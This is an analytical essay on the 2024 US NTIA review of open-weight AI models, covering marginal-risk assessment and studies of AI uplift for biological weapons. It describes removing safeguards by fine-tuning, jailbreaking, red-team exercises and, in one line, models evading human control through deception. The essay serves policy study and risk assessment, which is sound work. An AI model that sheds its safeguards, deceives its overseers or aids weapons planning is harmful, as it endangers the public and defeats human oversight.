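# The absence of catastrophic misuse in the 2024 US review of open-weight AI models and in later policy

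## The 2024 review and the question it had to answer

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, advised President Joe Biden that the government should not "at this time" stop developers from publishing the weights of powerful AI models, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. It recommended that the government watch for signs of danger and keep the option of restricting such models later. Nobody had publicly traced a catastrophe to a published model, and opponents of restrictions emphasized this. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report containing NTIA's advice, was more hesitant in its judgement than they were.

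### What happens when a developer releases weights

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by running it through a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer feeds the model data and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the developer's goals. Anyone who has the finished weights can skip this training, as NTIA (2024) pointed out when it announced the review, and can adapt the model to other purposes.

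Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which NTIA called an "open foundation model". The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets the public use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Some developers take an intermediate approach, such as giving weights only to vetted researchers. By 2024 Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and several others had published weights, though not always those of their best models.

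NTIA named three consequences of publishing a model's weights. One is that anyone can customise the model. Users can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on data they choose, such as text in a language the developer neglected. They can also compress it or merge it with other models. All of this takes far less skill and computing power than building a model from scratch. Users can apply the same techniques to remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and then share the altered version. Users can also get past a closed model's safeguards by "jailbreaking" it with cleverly worded prompts, but its developer can screen what they send. NTIA judged that such defences do not work reliably once the weights are public.

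A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses control of the model and can no longer see what people do with it. It cannot recall the weights or cut off an abusive user. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, but people who have already downloaded the weights can go on sharing them. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which no single party controls distribution. OpenAI, by contrast, told NTIA that it had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using ChatGPT, and that keeping the model behind its own service had helped.

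Finally, users can run an open-weight model on their own machines. This lets a hospital or a bank process confidential records without sending them to an AI company, but it also lets people misuse the model without an AI company seeing it. The largest models are a partial exception, because they tend to run in commercial data centres. Still, a lack of reported misuse is weaker evidence that none has occurred for open-weight models than for closed ones, whose developers can at least look for it.

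### From executive order to report

The review began with Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) cited both "substantial benefits to innovation" from open weights and "substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards within the model". It gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA, 270 days to consult the public and send the President a report with policy recommendations.

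The order confined the task to what it called dual-use foundation models. To count as one, a model must meet all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels).
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- People can apply it across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

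The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. The definition depends on what a model can do, or what someone could easily make it do, even if the model has safeguards and no one has yet done harm with it.

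NTIA read the size condition as a minimum of ten billion parameters and admitted that many capable open-weight models fall below it. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about eight billion, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, but only the older model was large enough to qualify. The image generators that people use to make sexual abuse material were also too small. NTIA discussed them anyway, so some of the best-documented misuse in the report comes from models outside its formal scope.

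NTIA's request for public comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, is dated 20 February 2024 and contains nine sets of questions. Several bear directly on what counts as evidence. NTIA asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models, and with those of other software and information resources. It asked how long open models take to match closed ones, and whether anyone can regain control of weights after release. It also asked how governments could make plans that hold up when some risks are unforeseen.

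NTIA adopted the comparative approach early. In *National Security and Open Weight Models*, a speech at a Washington think tank on 21 March, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson (2024), said the agency had already learned to focus on "marginal" risks, those that open weights add to what closed models and widely available information already make possible. Comments closed on 27 March, and NTIA (2024) counted 332. The agency also held two public events and drew its findings in large part from this feedback. In the review, NTIA therefore mostly weighed other people's submissions and published research. The 270-day deadline was 26 July, and NTIA published the report on 30 July.

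The report was not binding. In its press release, NTIA (2024) described itself as the executive branch agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, working mostly on broadband access and the use of radio spectrum. To restrict weights, the government would have had to use an existing power, such as export control law, or obtain a new one from Congress. NTIA mentioned both options but left the legal questions largely unexamined. The order behind the review was rescinded on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

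### The three options

NTIA considered restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or actively promoting openness.

Besides banning open weights, the government could restrict them by controlling exports, licensing the firms that receive them, requiring developers to widen access in stages, or reviewing releases beforehand. Supporters argued that such measures would keep tools such as models trained on biological data away from people who might turn them into weapons, and would deny rival states a shortcut. NTIA weighed these arguments against the damage to safety research and outside scrutiny, and the chance that talent and investment would move abroad. An American rule would also achieve little if developers in other countries kept publishing comparable models. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects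 the sharing of weights, much as some courts have found that it protects open-source software.

Under the opposite policy, the government could stand back and leave industry and researchers to find the risks, or it could actively support open models with subsidies and procurement rules. This policy would burden developers least. NTIA objected mainly that it would limit the government's ability to understand the risks as they developed or to prepare measures against them.

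NTIA chose monitoring, under which the government would gather evidence, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and step in if the added risks came to substantially outweigh the added benefits. The option appealed mainly because it gave officials time to build up staff and knowledge while research and business carried on. NTIA conceded that monitoring would be expensive, that compulsory disclosure could be intrusive, and that a badly run programme might drain public money without reducing risk much. It also conceded that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

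### What NTIA found about the evidence

NTIA's central finding was that the evidence at the time was "not sufficient to definitively determine" that open-weight models called for restrictions, or to establish that restrictions "will never be appropriate". The agency repeated this in its recommendations and specified that the missing evidence concerned marginal risk.

The two halves of the finding require very different amounts of evidence. Good evidence could show that a restriction is warranted now, but it is hard to imagine any evidence that could show a restriction will never be appropriate for any future model. So the finding sounds more balanced than the policy it supported, which keeps weights available while the doubt lasts. NTIA defended this default by arguing that a ban would cut off much of the research that might produce better evidence, and that restrictions on access would burden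 the field so heavily that they "should require significant evidence of risk". This puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict. It fits poorly with the same report's warning that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had developed or released the dangerous model. NTIA also stressed that weights cannot be recalled once they are released.

The shorter summaries left out most of this. The press release was headlined "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation". In the accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) kept one important limit, advising against restrictions "for currently available systems". The advocacy group Public Knowledge, responding on the day of publication, reported insufficient evidence to justify restrictions and mentioned the call for monitoring, but omitted the finding that the evidence could not rule restrictions out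 either.

### An empty record and three different claims

The *null misuse record* is the absence of any publicly documented catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model. (The phrase is not NTIA's.) Catastrophic misuse here means the deliberate use of a model in a way that contributes to mass casualties or to national damage on a comparable scale. There still seems to have been no documented case by the autumn of 2026. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026, makes predictions about a cyber, biological or chemical attack and treats it as still to come.

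Misuse of AI short of catastrophe has been reported. In July 2026 the researcher Antonia Juelich published a study of the jihadist group Boko Haram, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they described using AI to help design explosive devices and plan operations, and they named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Some said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich called its use of AI "conventional" in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. *The handler was the app*, by the former counterterrorism official Dexter Ingram, cites a tracker of more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. Neither the study nor the tracker establishes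 catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. The Boko Haram evidence is testimony without forensic confirmation, and both sources cover many AI tools without separating them, so they cannot be used to determine what open weights in particular contributed.

People who argue from the absence of catastrophic misuse tend to conflate three claims: that no catastrophe has been documented, that no marginal risk has been shown, and that no risk exists.

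"No catastrophe has been documented" is a statement about public reporting so far. A single well-documented case would disprove it. The statement can be true even if a catastrophe has occurred, either because nobody was in a position to notice or because those who noticed kept it secret.

"No marginal risk has been shown" is a claim about research, and research findings can differ from the record of actual misuse. A trial would demonstrate a marginal risk without hurting anyone if novices with an open-weight model did much better at a weapons-related task than novices with closed models and a search engine. A real attack with an open-weight model might demonstrate no marginal risk if the attacker could have had the same help from a closed chatbot. The claim is also too sweeping as a summary of the 2024 report. NTIA called the marginal risk unclear for CBRN weapons and for cyberattacks, but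 it found that open models lower the barrier to producing sexual abuse imagery, while the providers of closed models can block such requests more easily.

NTIA wrote that open weights could "plausibly exacerbate" the dangers AI poses to public safety, and it never claimed that they pose no risk. The lack of recorded catastrophic misuse is weak support for a claim of no risk, because that claim would include models nobody has built yet, and the record covers only what has happened and what people thought to look for. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the risks from advanced AI are "not only unobserved but unanticipated by analysts". The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* raises the possibility that the dangers of open-weight models will become clear only after a major misuse.

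Careful writers are still tempted to draw reassurance from a lack of recorded harm. In the autumn of 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted "little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert considered this open-weight model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, which its developer Anthropic had withheld from general release. Lambert inferred that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked. A run of critical software vulnerabilities followed. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

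## The marginal risk test the report applied

Without open-weight models, people could still do most of the same harm with other tools, such as a closed model, a search engine or a photo editor. NTIA therefore assessed the marginal risks of open-weight models, and it assessed their benefits the same way. Commenters generally agreed with this approach.

### Three comparisons

In NTIA's analysis, a risk counted as marginal only if it met all three of these conditions:

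- The risk is greater when a dual-use foundation model's weights are public than when they are private. If a closed chatbot would give an attacker the same help, the risk does not count.
- The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, which includes search engines and AI models too small to meet the executive order's definition.
- The risk comes from models that developers will release in the future, over and above the open-weight models already in circulation.

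NTIA wanted to avoid rules that treat open models more harshly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It looked only at future releases because restrictions work best on models that are not yet out. NTIA added that this condition matters most when the government is considering restricting weights.

Read literally, the condition that compares larger models with smaller ones counts the small image generators behind AI-generated sexual abuse material as part of the baseline for larger models. The analysis would then leave out one of the best-documented harms of open weights unless larger models made it worse. NTIA did not apply the condition that strictly.

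NTIA also did not say how large a difference had to be. It suggested only that restricting future models should depend on whether they present "substantially greater" marginal risks or benefits than existing ones. It did not conclude whether open weights pose more marginal risks than benefits, writing that models were changing too fast to tell.

### The six steps behind the test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gives the fullest account of the approach. It appeared a week after NTIA asked for public comments, and NTIA quoted it in its report, though on a different point. The paper's 25 authors worked at universities and at organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. The idea was slightly older. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) cites a Stanford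 policy brief from December 2023 for the view that other governance tools would address marginal risks better than limits on open models.

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, a routine exercise in computer security. It has six steps, which they worked through for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search other software for flaws:

1. Identify the threat. Analysts name the misuse, the people who might attempt it and the resources those people have. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to state-sponsored groups.
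2. Estimate the risk that exists without open foundation models. Attackers already have an advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them. They have long had "fuzzers", which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything. They also scan their own software with the attackers' tools, and some pay outsiders to report bugs.
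4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating vulnerability detection with open models. They also doubted that closed models would be much safer, since security staff search for flaws as part of their jobs and a provider cannot easily tell them from attackers. When the authors showed the same faulty code to ChatGPT and to the open-weight Llama 2, both spotted the problem.
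5. Judge how easily society can defend itself against the added risk. Researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers have.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that more capable models would not sharply shift the balance towards attackers.

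They concluded that the marginal risk was low. For sexually explicit images altered without the subject's consent, they found considerable marginal risk at the fourth step. Users could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and once someone shared that model, people with no expertise could use it far more easily than Photoshop. Developers of closed models could enforce guardrails against this, and cases of harm had already occurred.

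In the fourth step of the vulnerability example, the lack of known misuse is one reason for the low rating. It is a weak reason, because the paper also mentions dark-web advertisements for tools of this kind, and its authors could not tell whether those tools used open models. The rating also depends on the assumptions in the sixth step, and it applies to the models of early 2024. If Lambert is right that the open-weight GLM-5.3 matched Claude Mythos at hacking in 2026, someone would have to redo the analysis from the fourth step on.

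### What earlier studies had left out

Kapoor and colleagues also scored one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse on how fully it covered the six steps. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered them all. The table shows the seven studies' scores on the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk.

| Misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | What Kapoor and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
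| Targeted phishing emails | None | No analysis of whether the emails would get past the filters in email services and operating systems |
| Malware | None | No comparison with closed models or with information on the internet |
| Disinformation | None | Evidence that content gets cheaper to produce, but none that it persuades anyone or that distribution gets cheaper |
| Biological weapons | None | No comparison with information on the internet, and no analysis of jailbroken closed models |
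| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Little direct comparison with closed models or other tools |
| Intimate imagery | Partial | Evidence that open models drove the growth of image services, but no comparison with closed models or Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Evidence that such images were rare before, and that most of the AI-generated ones came from the openly available Stable Diffusion models |

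This exercise measured how complete the studies were, not how dangerous the models were, and the authors said an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. They chose the seven studies themselves and did not require a study to have set out to compare open models with anything. The study on voice cloning dates from 2019, before most of the models existed. The result therefore shows that hardly anyone had yet made the comparison properly, so the marginal risk could be high or low.

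On 27 March 2024, the day NTIA's consultation closed, 21 researchers, 16 of whom had co-written the paper, submitted a joint comment in their personal capacities, which is hosted by Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. They wanted NTIA to put marginal risk at the centre of its report and to direct federal agencies to assess it, fund research on it and consider it when buying AI systems. They also went further than the paper, which had called six studies incomplete. They wrote that these studies failed to provide "persuasive evidence" of marginal risk, and concluded that substantive requirements for developers "should be based on substantial empirical evidence". They made exceptions for abuse material and intimate imagery, but thought that even there the best places to intervene might be downstream of the weights. They told NTIA that it had limited evidence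 for a decisive recommendation, and NTIA came to a similar view in July.

### Evidence that arrives after release

NTIA's test uses a different baseline from the one in the paper. Kapoor and colleagues measured existing risks and defences as they would be without open foundation models. NTIA counted only what future releases add to past ones, so its baseline includes every model already released.

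Before a developer publishes a model, outside researchers cannot examine its weights, and the developer holds whatever evidence exists. After publication, researchers can test the model thoroughly and may find that it is dangerous, but by then a restriction can do little about it. The model has also become part of the standard against which NTIA would judge the next one, so the finding supports a restriction only if it also shows that the next model will be substantially more dangerous.

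NTIA acknowledged that most research on capabilities covers models already on the market, and that such research provides a baseline but cannot measure what a future release will add. It therefore warned that evidence for a restriction might come only after a model's release.

The absence of recorded catastrophic misuse has the same limitation, since that record also covers only released models. To address this, NTIA proposed studying the leading closed models, reasoning that open models would probably show similar abilities within months or years. This could warn the government before open models with those abilities were released, if it had access to the closed models and knew what to test for.

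### How small increases add up

A regulator could measure the marginal risk of each release perfectly and still overlook how much the total risk had grown. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science written for policymakers, found a "high-level consensus" in favour of assessing marginal risk, but also described how the approach could fail. If each model adds only a little to the risk from existing technology, a long series of acceptable releases could end with an unacceptably dangerous one. The report compared this to a frog in slowly heating water.

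Suppose a regulator permits any release that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by no more than 0.1 percentage points over what existing models already allow. Ten developers release models one after another, each adding 0.09 points, and all ten models pass. Together they add 0.9 points, nine times what the regulator would have accepted from a single release. The test doesn't limit the number of releases, so the total added risk can keep growing. The remedy in the 2025 report is to set a stable level of tolerable risk first and then compare the total risk with it.

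NTIA's version is especially vulnerable to this objection because its baseline resets with every release. The closed models it uses for comparison also become more capable over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If an open model stays that close, it will never stand out from the closed models of its time, however capable both become.

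Defenders of marginal risk can reasonably reply that a decision about a single release changes only the risk that release adds. Blocking the eleventh model does nothing about the first ten, and holding its developer responsible for the total risk would penalise that developer for what others did. The 2025 report endorsed marginal risk for a related reason, that it keeps interventions proportionate. The argument works less well for a standing policy, because a rule for all future releases does affect the total risk, and whoever writes it should take that total into account.

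Defences can also improve, and the 2025 report pointed out that better security and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low while models advance. Kapoor and colleagues had included such improvements in their fifth step. In the invented example, the total would not grow if defenders cancelled out each 0.09-point increase before the next release. Whether they do is an empirical question that checking one release at a time will not answer. The original framework allows a better check, because Kapoor and colleagues let analysts use other baselines, including hypothetical ones. An analyst could reveal the accumulated risk by comparing every new model with a world that has no open foundation models.

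NTIA included a caveat that addresses part of the objection. It wrote that using marginal risk did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because "other equally unsafe systems already exist", and that the risks of both open and closed models needed managing. This is sensible, but none of the three conditions implements it. By NTIA's definition, a model exactly as dangerous as those already in circulation poses no marginal risk. An absolute limit would have to come from the thresholds that NTIA wanted the government to develop later.

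### How the baseline can decide the answer

OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, show how much a model's marginal risk depends on what it is compared with. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on a test of the practical knowledge and troubleshooting involved in biological risks. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

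gpt-oss added almost nothing compared with the two Chinese models. It also added no ability compared with OpenAI's closed model, although its users escaped the company's monitoring. Compared with a world without such models, it offered nearly expert answers on this test to anyone who downloaded it. All three comparisons are legitimate, so advocates on either side could choose the one that suits their case. Even the last does not establish a serious risk, because scoring well on a test is not the same as giving practical help with a weapon. OpenAI also fine-tuned the models for harmful purposes and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts, reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability.

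Closed models are also an awkward baseline because their safeguards can change. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are safe, since their safeguards can fail, and a fair comparison has to allow for that. But the worse closed developers are at stopping jailbreaks, the smaller the marginal risk of open weights appears. If closed developers then fix their safeguards, the marginal risk of every open model rises, even though the open models have not changed.

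### Marginal risk in developers' own frameworks

Many AI companies have published frameworks that set out which capabilities would lead them to add safeguards or hold a model back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises twelve of them, and most rely on fixed tiers of capability or risk. Meta's framework, for instance, rules out releasing a model that reaches its "high" level. Unlike NTIA's baseline, fixed tiers do not reset with each release, but their definitions can still include a comparison. OpenAI's "high" tier covers models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and what counts as existing will change over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that such frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, and that outsiders have done little to check whether companies comply.

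The most detailed attempt to adapt marginal risk to open weights comes partly from a company that publishes them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, wrote for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3. They gave marginal risk a narrower job than NTIA had. In their scheme, the comparison with the best closed models determines how much scrutiny a release gets:

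- A model that exceeds the closed frontier warrants the most intensive testing, with outside audits and continuous monitoring.
- A model level with the frontier requires standardised evaluations and shared safety guidance.
- A model well below it needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance by developers and the open-model community.

Separate "red lines" determine whether the developer releases the model at all. They mark unacceptable outcomes in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and the developer suspends the release if the model crosses one. Tse and colleagues also argued that an open-weight model should be considered dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one, because the developer has to assume that well-resourced users will remove its safeguards and draw out its full capabilities.

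This answers part of the rising-baseline objection, since a red line does not move when a competitor publishes a dangerous model. Tse and colleagues also told developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities warrants a different threshold. The weak point is that models well below the frontier get only a simplified evaluation. As the frontier rises, this group comes to include models that would once have received the closest scrutiny, and a simplified evaluation is less likely to show that one of them has crossed a red line.

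Tse and colleagues also doubted that a comparison made at release can settle how much harm a model will eventually do. They noted that DeepSeek-R1's stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can jailbreak the model, and that further fine-tuning can weaken its protections. They advised developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training, tools or form of release. Z.AI had let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights.

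The marginal risk test depends on measurements that few people have made. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* noted that most research did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones, and cites Kapoor and colleagues' paper from two years earlier.

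## Evidence on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

Catastrophic misuse would most plausibly involve a weapon of mass destruction, so the case that open weights had led to no catastrophe depended heavily on evidence about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. NTIA made its most confident claim on this subject, writing that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with what anyone could find on the Internet. Uplift is how much better someone performs a harmful task with a model than without it.

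### A flat statement and its endnote

The sentence's endnote cites no study in support. It mentions only a possible counterexample, AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins), and links to a company blog post. NTIA did not discuss whether AlphaFold makes it easier for anyone to develop a weapon.

Earlier on the same page, NTIA wrote that it "remains unclear" how the CBRN information in open models compares with what people can get from closed models and search engines. If so, nobody could know that no model offered uplift. NTIA could more safely have written that no published study had demonstrated any. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security came closer to this in its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), writing that public information suggested that current language models "do not substantially assist in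 bioweapons planning today".

Both statements are about what models can do for people, not about whether anyone has attacked.

NTIA qualified its statement by warning that future models might pose risks if developers trained them on confidential or specially curated CBRN data, or if they became much better at multi-step reasoning. It also singled out biological design tools, which are models that work with biological material such as DNA sequences and proteins. These tools might create new information, whereas a language model mostly passes on existing information. Few had reached the ten billion parameters that would bring them within the review, but NTIA thought sufficiently capable ones deserved attention at any size.

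NTIA also pointed out that information may not be the main obstacle to building a weapon. Producing the pathogen, toxin or chemical still takes expertise and laboratory equipment. Motive, the law and access to materials matter too. A model could therefore make a would-be attacker better informed without making an attack much more likely.

### RAND's experiment

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), an experiment published by the research organisation RAND, tested whether chatbots helped people plan a biological attack. NTIA cited it in four endnotes to its pages on public safety, more than any other study of biological risk. NTIA cited it for the point that the comparison with search engines was unclear and for the warning that past evaluations might not cover every model, but not for the claim that no model offered uplift.

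The experiment was a red-team exercise, in which researchers play attackers. Twelve teams of three each had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan for one of four scenarios. The attackers in these scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a chatbot called LLM A, and one had the internet and a chatbot called LLM B.

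Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and operational feasibility, discussing their disagreements before settling on final scores. Mouton and colleagues measured each plan's viability by multiplying its two scores and taking the square root. Because an attack must be feasible both biologically and operationally, a plan that scored 5 and 1 got a viability of only 2.2, while a plan that scored 3 on both got 3.

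| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below teams without one. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.64). None of the plans was sound enough for an attacker to carry out.

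Mouton and colleagues estimated that their sample could detect a change of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. The scores in the table give a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. The study would probably have missed a half-point improvement in the plans from using chatbots.

Differences between teams mattered more than access to a chatbot. Three extra teams worked on the third scenario with a chatbot. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of all fifteen. The other team, made up of people skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, scored highest, at 5.24. However, its chat logs and interviews suggested that it succeeded because it read the scientific literature carefully. Only four experts scored its plan, and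 they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

The study also provides little evidence about open weights. RAND did not name the two chatbots or say whether their weights were public. Both dated from the summer of 2023 and had safeguards. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users often went back to Google. LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. The researchers did not test any model that had been fine-tuned or stripped of its safeguards, although open weights make these changes easy. They noted that such models might be less capable, but that later versions could be more capable and less restricted.

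RAND's experiment looked only at the planning of a biological attack. RAND concluded that such planning was beyond the language models of the time, but also wrote that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that RAND had probably overstated its findings when it concluded that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack.

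RAND also reported that the Global Terrorism Database listed 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, of which only 36, or about one in 5,800, involved a biological weapon. Those 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, or about nine in total. This record supports NTIA's point about physical obstacles. It also means that a year or two without a biological catastrophe is only weak evidence about the effect of chatbots. At the historical rate, there would be less than one biological attack a year, usually with no deaths. Even if chatbots had doubled that rate, there would most likely have been no catastrophe by July 2024.

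### Biological models that nobody had tested

The RAND study was one of several small studies available to NTIA. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security summarised them in its comment and agreed that none had found that AI models gave a statistically significant advantage over search engines in planning an attack. In an OpenAI study, experts with access to GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy on all five measures of planning. None of those gains was statistically significant either, but the centre thought they suggested that later models might help.

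The centre's more serious objection was that researchers had not tested the models most likely to be dangerous. None of the small studies had measured how much a language model would help if it were deliberately trained on relevant material, such as the virology literature, or combined with a biological design tool. The centre also knew of no published evaluation of how much design tools such as Evo or RFdiffusion would help someone design a weapon. NTIA's statement about "no current models" also applied to these models, for which there were no supporting results.

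Evo's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data as a precaution. Because the model's weights were public, others could add such data later at a fraction of the original cost. Less than a month after the release, someone had fine-tuned Evo on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. NTIA quoted this example in an endnote. It shows that the developers could not prevent others from adding the kind of data they had excluded, but not that Evo became dangerous as a result.

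The gap in evaluation methods closed slowly. In December 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* still found very few publicly available ways to evaluate the risks of biological AI models, and suggested adapting existing performance tests. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) took up the problem that Evo had raised, using hostile fine-tuning to test how robust an open-weight genome model's safeguards were. Such tests examine the model itself, but measuring uplift also requires testing what people can do with it.

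The centre also expected the physical obstacles to shrink. Machines were doing more laboratory work, including some that researchers could hire remotely, and language models had shown some skill at directing them. By September 2026, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) had reported that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on some laboratory-automation tasks. This weakens NTIA's reassurance but doesn't refute it, because an attacker would still need access to an automated laboratory.

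### Trials with novices

The US government began to examine how AI models could help with practical laboratory work at about the time NTIA published its report. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) described evaluations that Los Alamos National Laboratory had started in July 2024. People asked GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, for help with standard tasks such as keeping cells alive outside the body. The aim was to learn about benefits for science as well as risks.

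The largest laboratory trial so far, by the research group Active Site, is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked through five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The models were the leading closed ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

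The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though this difference just missed statistical significance. They also got further through the steps of most tasks. Pooling all the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced people's chances of success or helped them quite a lot, but it probably didn't give them a huge advantage.

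Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and novices would have struggled to notice the errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

Like RAND's, this trial had trouble detecting moderate effects. The researchers had assumed beforehand that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues cautioned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because the participants were beginners using general-purpose chatbots from mid-2025, and more specialised tools or more skilled users might do better. But the researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into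 separate tasks, which removed difficulties a real attacker would face.

Novices gained far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts who had only the internet, and novices with language models beat those experts on three. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

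The headline figure needs some caution because ten people answered the question-based sets, the other 47 each typically did a single programming task, and participants knew whether they had AI. Even so, the gap was so large that NTIA's statement no longer holds for 2025 models, at least on written and computer-based tasks. Those models did not exist in July 2024, so the study cannot show that the statement was wrong when NTIA made it.

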